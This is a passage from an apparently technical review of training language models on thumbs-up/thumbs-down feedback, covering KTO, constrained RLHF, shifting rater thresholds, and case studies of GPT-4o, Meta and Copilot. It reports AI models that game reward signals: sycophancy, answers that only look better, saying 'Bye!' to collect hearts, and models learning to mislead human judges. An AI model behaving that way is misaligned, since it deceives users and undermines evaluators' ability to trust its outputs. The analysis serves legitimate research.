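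If only 10% of coding answers get a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down on code has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A coding answer with a 25% acceptance rate has raw log-odds of −1.1, but its log-odds relative to the average for code are +1.1, so training encourages it. The correction works equally well if the average is low because coders are strict, since it removes the average log-odds for each type of prompt, whatever the cause. It can't correct for a June panel that is stricter than the January panel on the same prompts.

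In one experiment, a basic classifier's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 12.2% of the time, and the full method's beat them 16.2% of the time. KTO failed to align the smaller of the two models on two of the three datasets. But Jung and colleagues simulated the labels by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so every prompt had the same rather strict cutoff.

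### Where the labels come from now

Several recent projects use KTO with labels that come from rules, tests or other models, so no user's threshold is involved. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses KTO as the middle stage in training agents that search the web. It labels a whole search as desirable if the search is complete and the evidence supports the answer. Undesirable searches include those that reach a wrong answer, run out of time or continue after finding enough evidence.

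On 200 difficult search questions, KTO raised the smaller agent's accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0% and the larger one's from 65.0% to 66.5%. DPO lowered accuracy to 49.5% and 63.5%, respectively. The larger agent's gain with KTO is three questions, and Chen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They also note that the KTO and DPO runs differed in how the data was arranged as well as in method.

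After KTO, both agents ran out of time more often, although the labels counted this as undesirable. For the larger agent, timeouts rose from 15.5% to 26.0%. Chen and colleagues report that KTO made the agents more inclined to check their own work. One label for a whole search combines several requirements, and a model can improve on some while getting worse on others. A later training stage, in which the agents learned from new searches, reduced timeouts to 4.5%.

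Accept-or-reject labels are more precise when they apply to smaller units. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits programs into functions and labels each one by whether it passes automatic tests. With this method, the paper's smallest model scored 11.5% higher on one difficult coding benchmark and 7.7% higher on another than it did with ordinary KTO.

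When an AI judge replaced the tests, it marked too many functions as failures and training got worse. A judge that is uniformly too strict can still rank answers correctly if it scores each one many times. Here each function had only one label, so when the judge wrongly failed a correct function, training made that function less likely.

Other researchers have changed where the reference point or the labels come from. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it word by word. Calculating z₀ for these models takes too much computation, so the paper uses the average implied reward of the current batch instead. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original about 62% to 66% of the time. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*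 (2025) describes a method that labels extra answers by checking whether the model's own reward for each one exceeds a cutoff.

Accept-or-reject labels are less sensitive to small changes in standards when their cutoffs are far apart. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) labels an answer desirable only if every evaluator scores it at least 7, and undesirable only if every evaluator scores it at most 4. It leaves out answers in between and those on which the evaluators disagree too much. Only 3.45% of candidates remain, with an average score of 9.23 for desirable answers and 2.42 for undesirable ones. If the evaluators became one point stricter, some answers would drop out of the dataset, but no desirable answer would become undesirable. However, the model gets no examples between 4 and 7, where the boundary of "good enough" would probably lie.

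## Training to a threshold, and keeping the threshold steady

KTO and BCO learn from pass/fail labels, yet they keep making passing answers more probable. A developer could instead stop training once answers reach a level that counts as good enough. The developer would need to know what users consider good enough, and users' standards would need to stay roughly the same as the model improves.

### The case for stopping early

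In the acceptance formula, an answer whose perceived quality is 2.2 units above the threshold passes 90% of the time. One more unit raises this to 96%, and another raises it to 98.5%. A reward measured in log-odds instead rises by the same amount with each unit, so the incentive to improve an answer is as strong above 90% as below it.

Continuing to train can also do harm, because a reward model overrates some answers and further training makes those answers more common. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this using a "gold standard" reward model in place of human judges. Past a certain point, training that raised the ordinary reward model's score lowered the gold standard score. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. It typically produces long-winded answers and invented facts that make a model sound like an expert.

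Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, called the turning point the *proxy point* and tried to train up to it but not beyond. They used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line matched what a person had said, and another whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

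Their method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward at its proxy point. Each reward has a weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, that rises during training while the reward is below its proxy point and falls, below zero if necessary, when the reward is above it. This version outperformed ordinary RLHF and held up better when the researchers trained three times as long. A version that treated the proxy points as minimums did almost as well.

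The targets had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, the model improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower quality. When they set them 10% too high, training went past the useful range and quality suffered. The best pair of targets differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately, because the rewards were correlated.

A proxy point shows where a reward model stops being a reliable measure of quality, but people may be satisfied before or after that point. A developer can safely stop training once users are satisfied if that happens before the proxy point. If their threshold lies beyond it, more training against the same reward model won't reach it, and the developer needs a better one. As Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, finding the proxy point requires some access to the true measure of quality. Their experiment had no human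 judges.

### Later work on limits and stopping rules

Several later papers developed the idea of training under constraints. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with a language model as the reward model. In *L3MS Lagrange Large Language Models*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on a task while requiring it to meet application-specific standards. The original method's theoretical guarantee covered the average of the models produced during training but not the last one, which is the one a developer would release. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this for RLHF with minimum thresholds.

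A simpler approach is to stop training when there are signs of trouble. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops a training run when outside evaluations get worse. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. The system has not yet been tested on real training runs.

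Developers can also cap the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes bounded rewards that give less and less additional credit as scores rise. The acceptance rate is a reward of this kind, but it has a drawback described in the previous section: the strength of training depends on how strict the judges are.

Training that stops only when the reward levels off may stop too late. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may start to fall while the reward is still rising, and argues that a stopping rule needs a protected source of evidence about quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, among other checks, human judgments that played no part in training. But the people making these judgments may have changed their thresholds since training began.

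### SITAlign: one goal to maximize, others to satisfy

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) borrows Simon's idea more directly. The paper argues that people often maximize one goal and only want the others to be acceptable. Its method, SITAlign, applies this while a model is writing, without retraining it. At each step, SITAlign considers ten candidates for the next word or part of a word. It samples ways the answer might continue from each candidate and estimates the scores the finished answer would get. It then looks for the probabilities π that maximize

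E[Q₁] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[Q₂] ≥ θ

Here Q₁ is the expected score on the main goal, such as helpfulness, and Q₂ is the expected score on a goal that only has to reach the threshold θ, such as harmlessness. The solution makes the probability of each candidate proportional to

π_ref · exp[(Q₁ + λQ₂) / β]

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on harmlessness. It is zero when the constraint is met with room to spare, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. Solving for λ exactly at every word would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

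Suppose only two answers are possible and the original model is equally likely to write either. One scores 2 for helpfulness and −16 for harmlessness, and the other scores 1 and −8. β is 1, and the threshold for average harmlessness is −12. Without the constraint, the model would write the more helpful answer 73% of the time, and harmlessness would average −13.8. A λ of 1/8 makes the two answers equally likely and brings the average to −12, which satisfies the constraint. But half of the answers still score −16, which is below the threshold.

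The threshold of −12 comes from a pilot test. The researchers generated responses to prompts from a safety dataset, scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 whether each was harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. This suggests there is little to gain from pushing the score much higher. But the responses came from a model that nobody had steered toward high scores. Once a system selects responses for scoring above −12, the reward model may overrate more of them, and the 90% figure may no longer hold.

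In the main experiments, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model and counted wins and ties. On the same safety dataset, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 percentage points higher than that of MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted mixture of goals. MOD scored higher on harmlessness, as expected, because SITAlign is designed to give up harmlessness beyond the threshold. The researchers set the threshold for "harmless enough" at matching or beating the baseline in half of the comparisons, which is a modest requirement.

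GPT-4 helped choose the threshold and also judged the results, so the experiments don't show that people would choose the same one. The threshold stayed fixed during each test, but a developer can change it without retraining the model, which is useful if standards differ between users or rise over time. SITAlign still maximizes its main goal without an upper limit, and the paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

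### Learning from people with different aspirations

A developer who doesn't know people's thresholds may still have examples of what those people consider acceptable. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) train a system on demonstrations of a task, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. They assume each demonstration was good enough for the person who gave it, even if it was slow or jerky, and they don't try to estimate what that person was aiming for.

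Their method tries to beat each demonstration on every measure of cost at once. Suppose one pilot lands 2 meters from the target with a rotation speed of 5, and another lands 4 meters away with a rotation speed of 3. A landing 2 meters away with a speed of 3 is at least as good as both demonstrations on both measures, so both pilots should accept it, however they weigh accuracy against smoothness. A landing 3 meters away with a speed of 2 is sure to satisfy the second pilot but may not satisfy the first, who landed closer. Training penalizes the system on each measure where it fails to beat a demonstration by a margin, and ignores demonstrations it already beats by that margin.

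Shah and colleagues compared how often each system beat unseen demonstrations on every measure with how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. On the spacecraft task, the main version of their method did so about as often as a random demonstration (1.03 times), and a version that learned its own measures did so 2.24 times as often. The older methods almost never did. On two of the three simulated robots, however, an older method called GAIL had higher rates. With demonstrations from human players, the main version averaged 193 points, the players averaged 173, and the older methods all had negative averages. Most other versions of the new method also did badly on the human data.

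*Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (2024), a paper on an earlier version, notes that a machine has room to satisfy many people at once when their aspirations are far below what it can do. A developer could try the same with contract summaries by collecting ones that tenants wrote for themselves and training a model to beat each one on every quality that matters. Listing all those qualities would be hard, though, and a tenant who could write only a poor summary may expect a better one from an assistant. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that new demonstrations resemble the old ones, so it wouldn't hold if people became more ambitious after using the system. Shah and colleagues leave experiments on changing standards to future work.

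### When the judge adapts

Suppose a developer retrains a model each round until users accept 90% of its answers. If users perceive quality correctly, the model's quality q must exceed their threshold τ by 2.2. Between rounds, users get used to the model, and their threshold moves a fifth of the way toward the model's current quality, as in Cyert and March's averaging rule. The threshold rises by 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44, and acceptance falls to σ(1.76), or about 85%. Retraining the model to 90% acceptance restores the 2.2 gap, so the threshold rises by another 0.44 after each round.

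Each round requires only a small improvement, but ten rounds together require 4.4 units. By then, users would accept an answer from the first round only 10% of the time. Aiming for "good enough" therefore leads training to pursue ever-higher quality, just as maximizing does, but in small steps. If the reward model has a proxy point anywhere along the way, training will eventually pass it.

The model may also run out of ways to improve. Training could still restore 90% acceptance by making answers look better, raising b instead of q by 0.44 a round. After five such rounds, the answers would look 2.2 units better than they are, and the acceptance rate would not show the difference.

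If the developer stops retraining, acceptance falls to 67% after five rounds and approaches 50%. If the threshold adapted more slowly, moving only a twentieth of the way each round, acceptance would dip from 90% to 89% between retrainings. A developer could easily mistake that dip for noise, but the threshold would still keep rising indefinitely.

The one-fifth figure is only an illustration, and a standard based on a fixed need wouldn't move at all. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling, reward modeling and training with a judge that couldn't adapt because it was a reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains became smaller after the third round. Retraining can gradually get closer to the target if the judge doesn't keep moving it by adapting.

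Developers have several possible remedies, which deal with a rising threshold in different ways:

| Remedy | What it does about a rising threshold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | Reveals the rise | Small studies of repeated ratings |
| Models of judge severity | Estimates the rise and subtracts it | Educational testing, and scores of one AI interviewer |
| Written rubrics | Tries to prevent it by spelling out the standard | Mixed results with human and AI judges |
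| Error feedback | Replaces the judge's standard with known answers | Laboratory experiments, some with unwanted side effects |
| Discounting old labels | Follows it | Training experiments with simulated changes |

### Measuring the threshold and subtracting it

Borderline anchor items are the best for detecting a change in the threshold. In the example, the rise of 0.44 in the threshold lowers acceptance of an anchor at the old threshold from 50% to 39%, but lowers acceptance of an anchor that used to pass 90% of the time only to 85%. Assuming independent judgments, a developer would need about 330 labels per round on borderline anchors to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, compared with about 760 on the easier ones. The study that gave each researcher a single control idea shows that a few anchors can't establish much.

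Developers usually can't add anchors after the ratings have been collected. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates an output twice, and information about when people gave their ratings is missing.

A severity model, such as the Rasch model, can use anchor results to correct for changes in how strict judges are. If acceptance of the anchors falls from 50% to 39%, their log-odds fall by about 0.44, so the judges' estimated severity rises by 0.44. Suppose the same judges accept 85% of a new AI model's answers. Adding 0.44 back to the log-odds of that rate implies that the earlier judges would have accepted about 90%. Zhang and Esposito corrected their interview scores in a similar way. The correction works only if judges have become stricter by the same amount about every aspect of quality.

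Under the Rasch model, it is also possible to remove the threshold without estimating it. Suppose a judge rates two summaries with the same threshold and gives one a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down. The probability that summary A is the one with the thumbs-up is

P(A up, B down | one of each) = σ(q_A − q_B)

The threshold cancels exactly, as it does in a comparison, but pairs with matching labels drop out. If each answer has a 90% chance of acceptance, only 18% of pairs contain one accepted and one rejected answer, compared with 50% when both answers are right at the threshold and each has a 50% chance.

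*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) applies a similar idea to numerical ratings. It uses data from 50 people who had watched AI agents learn three video games and continuously scored their play for five or ten minutes. Nearly identical behavior often got very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen think expectations changed, with people perhaps rewarding exploration at first but later wanting the agent to head for the goal. The plots show only that scores varied, not that people became stricter, so lapses of attention could also explain the inconsistency.

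To address this, they compared only ratings given within about five seconds of each other and treated small differences as ties. They then trained a separate reward model for each person. With data from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on the raw scores in all three games. With data from all 50 people, these agents did slightly worse in one game. Having the 50 reward models vote on each comparison gave the best results overall, and in two games it beat expert-designed rewards.

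A person watching a game gives many ratings in five seconds, but a tenant may rate one summary a month. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be to compare ratings from a single conversation. But those ratings would usually be for answers to different requests, and the user might hold them to different standards.

### Writing the standard down

It is easier to specify in a rubric what judges should look for than how strict they should be. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers disagreed about pauses even though they shared a rubric. For contract summaries, judges' standards can drift much more on "is clear enough for a tenant" than on "states the correct notice period".

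*RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on narrow criteria can learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while their overall quality gets worse. For example, a summary might mention every clause on the list and still be confusing. The paper describes one remedy, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out some criteria at random at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor*'s own method is meant to repair faults in the rubric before training.

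An AI judge with a fixed rubric doesn't get used to better answers as people do, but its standard can move when someone edits the rubric. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that natural-looking changes to a rubric's wording could shift an AI judge's preferences on one kind of material while its results on the usual benchmark stayed normal. On the affected material, accuracy fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Models trained on the judge's labels picked up the shift. Using several judges, giving examples and checking against more benchmarks reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Anchor items can also miss such a shift unless they resemble the material the judge will rate.

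Feedback about errors could correct a judge who misses an incorrect notice period, but not one whose idea of clear writing has changed. In the laboratory experiments, this feedback also made people too reluctant to report whatever had become rare.

### Giving old labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO for changing preferences, called non-stationary DPO. It gives a label from time t the weight

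γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 time steps, and all past labels together never count for more than 20 steps' worth of new ones.

The researchers tested the method by changing the source of the preferences partway through a dataset. In one experiment, the preferences came from one AI reward model in the early data and a different one later. In another, they moved gradually from survey opinions in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The researchers measured how often the trained model favored the answer preferred under the latest standard. Non-stationary DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points after sudden changes and by about 10 after gradual ones, and it did as well as ordinary DPO when nothing had changed. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

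The largest gains came from extreme changes. In the experiment that switched reward models, the two methods did about equally well unless the old and new models disagreed on more than 70% of pairs. In another experiment, the researchers chose γ using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. All the labels were comparisons, in which a uniform rise in the threshold cancels out. The results therefore apply to cases where people change which answer they prefer, and don't show how well discounting would work when users only become stricter about giving a thumbs-up.

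Discounting older labels is wasteful if judges haven't changed. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where the simulated judge stayed the same, combining the labels from every round worked far better than the alternatives, including using only the latest labels.

Real people's preferences can be hard to place between these extremes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that AI models predicted moral preferences less accurately for people whose answers were unstable. The researchers also tested whether models trained on one session became less accurate over later sessions. For models trained on the second session, the evidence of a decline fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If instability is mostly noise, old labels are as useful as new ones.

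Discounting also works badly for some kinds of change. In a small test with data on wines, *ANML* (2026) found that giving old data less weight reduced errors from 14.4% to 12.6% when some of the old labels had become wrong. When the measurements had shifted but the labels were still right, it increased errors by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. A new assistant could cause both kinds of change at once, by writing different summaries and by raising users' standards. Anchor items would help show whether the January labels were still right.

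Even where discounting works, it makes training follow the latest standard and doesn't keep the standard steady. In the adapting-judge example, discounting would help the model reach 90% acceptance sooner after each rise in the threshold, but the threshold would then rise again.

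## What happened when assistants were trained on user ratings

The training experiments described so far mostly used simulated judges or labels collected outside everyday use. OpenAI and Meta have both trained assistants on real users' reactions and published accounts of the results.

Both companies also ran *A/B tests*, in which different groups of users get different versions of a product at the same time. If a company assigns users at random, the test helps narrow down why an acceptance rate has risen, because a general fall in users' standards would affect both versions and neither group should start out more lenient than the other. But the new version's rate could still be higher because its answers are better, because they only look better, or because they lower users' thresholds.

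### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users immediately complained about flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation). On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

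In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that the combination may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also wrote that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

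Changes that are harmless on their own can encourage flattery when combined. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for it. With one or two of the changes, flattery still lowers the score, so testing each change separately would not reveal a problem. With all three, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes results for a version trained without the ratings but otherwise in the same way, which would show how much the ratings mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer about the cause. Drawing on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, they report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

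Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

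The A/B test result is good evidence that users reacted more favorably to the new version, but it can't show that the answers were better. The complaints suggest that many of them only looked better. Flattery may also be pleasant at first and tiresome after many answers, in which case the perception error b would start high and fall with use. Or the people who complained may have had different tastes from those in the test.

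Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them, and a new model can change who does. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. That gives 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 67% approval. If a friendlier model makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, approval rises to 80% although nobody is more satisfied. Even in a randomized test, a new model can therefore shift the mix of raters toward more lenient ones.

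OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if users tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction would have to be measured carefully. According to four employees, users in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to the flattering version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day while it reinforced their delusions. If success were measured by the number of returning users, these people would count as successes.

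An A/B test also compares a new version only with an existing one, so it can miss faults that both share. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If each release is only slightly more flattering than the last, the change may not look alarming in any single comparison.

### Meta's experiment with "love" reactions

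*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of training on a binary signal. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep people using the chatbot.

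Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, which puts the average message 6.9 units below the threshold for a heart in the acceptance formula. Most of the other 999 were presumably acceptable, so that threshold is far above "good enough". But the training data labeled every message without a heart as 0.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

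| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000, a rise of about 0.25 units in the acceptance formula. The 95% interval is about 19% to 37% for this increase and about 1% to 19% for the moderate version. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

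The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on experts' comparisons. If the reward model's scale is accurate, then for a pair of answers with the average difference in scores, experts would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it means the aggressive version probably didn't get its extra hearts by giving better answers in general.

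The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be part of what users want. The answers may have been better for those users in a way that the helpfulness score missed. The signal is less trustworthy for factual questions, since Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

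The aggressive version also learned to end conversations for no reason. It answered gibberish with "Bye!" and said it again on the next turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because satisfied users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation.

But goodbyes can explain only a little of the increase. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2% more of its messages. If those messages earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, and most of the 28% increase would come from other changes, such as tone. The experiment doesn't show whether the warmer tone made answers seem better or made users more willing to click.

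Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. This resembles the constrained methods described earlier, since it maximizes hearts while requiring helpfulness to meet a standard.

### Accepted code suggestions

Programmers give a different kind of binary signal when they accept or reject an assistant's code suggestions. They have to work with whatever they accept, so they are more like Simon's homeowner than an examiner.

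GitHub uses this signal to choose between models for its Copilot assistant's "next edit suggestions", which predict the change a programmer will make next. It tests promising models on a small share of live requests and tracks how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions. During reinforcement learning, another AI model provides the reward using written grading criteria, so programmers' decisions affect which model GitHub releases but don't directly train it.

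Each of three releases in 2025 had a higher acceptance rate than the version it replaced. The last column below is the product of the two published changes, assuming both are relative and the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | About +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | About the same |
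| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | About −4.5% |

In May and November, programmers saw fewer suggestions and accepted a larger share of them. GitHub had deliberately made the model offer suggestions less often after complaints about interruptions, so this may be a real improvement. But withholding weak suggestions can raise the average quality of what programmers see without making any suggestion better. An assistant that refused to summarize difficult contracts could raise its approval rate in the same way.

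Programmers' thresholds also differ. Some told GitHub that suggestions appeared too readily, while others wanted more. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found in industrial data that personal habits and the project help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. The paper proposes a filter that predicts each programmer's response before showing a suggestion. This filter could match individual thresholds, but it would have trouble detecting when one fell, because programmers can't accept suggestions they never see.

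### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT the same day (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic, and VentureBeat reports that it cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users called the new model cold, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

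Several things had changed at once. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes anger over the loss of favorite models and over a new system that chose which model would answer. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users had lost a working routine and others felt they had lost a companion.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to contain demands for rights or a say in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%). Someone can object to losing a choice without finding the new answers unacceptable, so the protest is a poor measure of users' thresholds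 for "good enough".

A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), is consistent with this. About 15% of the posts it could classify were about experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

OpenAI soon changed GPT-5 as well, making its tone warmer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Those tests did not cover every risk of a warmer model. OpenAI later tested how the August 15 version handled emotional reliance, and it scored 0.507, compared with 0.976 for the October version. GPT-5 as first released has no score, so the warmer tone may not have caused the low score.

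When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that feedback about warmth and creative work had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). It did not say whether that feedback was thumbs-up ratings, written complaints or both, or how much weight ratings now have in training. The data policies described earlier establish only that rated conversations may be used.

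### Adapted standards or a lasting taste for warmth

Users may have disliked GPT-5 because GPT-4o had raised the amount of warmth they expected, or because they have a lasting taste for warmth that GPT-4o happened to satisfy. What we should expect to happen next depends on which explanation is right.

Suppose GPT-4o's answers have a perceived quality of 2, GPT-5's have 1, and experienced users have a threshold of 2. These users would accept 27% of GPT-5's answers at first. If their threshold moved 30% of the way toward GPT-5's quality each month, as in Cyert and March's rule, they would accept 33% after one month and 47% after six. If the threshold reflected a lasting taste, acceptance would stay at 27%.

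Blind comparisons give some evidence about taste. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 paid raters compare the two models in 850 conversations on personal topics. The raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. On a public blind-testing website, a slight majority of the people who posted their results favored GPT-5, according to VentureBeat, but this group was self-selected.

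The near-even results suggest that the average person has no strong preference for GPT-4o's style, though a minority might. They also provide little evidence about adaptation, because people judge both options in a comparison against the same threshold, so a shift in that threshold wouldn't change which one they prefer.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared models on 14 scripted emotional conversations. An AI judge gave GPT-4o an average of 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. This might suggest that users' perceptions had changed more than the answers, although most of the complaints were not about GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge that scores nearly everything close to 9 may miss the warmth that users valued.

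Changes in public opinion are also hard to interpret. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,000 Reddit posts and found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. Users may have adapted by then, but OpenAI had also made the model warmer. Over a longer period, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, as we would expect if users' standards were rising. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% to 27%, so standards can't be rising fast enough everywhere to cancel out improvements.

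When OpenAI prepared to remove GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They had had six months to adapt, but the most attached users had been able to go back to GPT-4o, so many of them may never have spent that time with its replacement. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but the other 99.9% included people who had adapted, people who had never minded the change and people who couldn't select GPT-4o.

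OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by moving randomly chosen users to GPT-5 at different times and asking all of them to rate the same unlabeled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 every month. If standards adapt, ratings of the GPT-5 answers should recover as people get used to GPT-5, and users who had never tried GPT-4o should not dislike them even at the start. If the taste for warmth is lasting, the ratings should stay low, and some users who had never tried GPT-4o should share that taste. The company would also have to keep surveying people who stopped using ChatGPT, or the average could recover because the least satisfied users had left.

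## Experiments on whether models change the people who judge them

The accounts from OpenAI and Meta do not show whether training changed the users who judged the models, but other researchers have studied the judges more directly. Some found that training can make wrong answers look right, which raises b in the acceptance formula. Others trained a model that learned which users were easiest to please and treated them differently. A few followed people through weeks of conversations and found signs that their standards had changed. But no study seems to have shown yet that a trained model lowered the threshold τ at which people accept its answers.

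### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues checked people's verdicts on AI answers against the correct verdicts in two tasks. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

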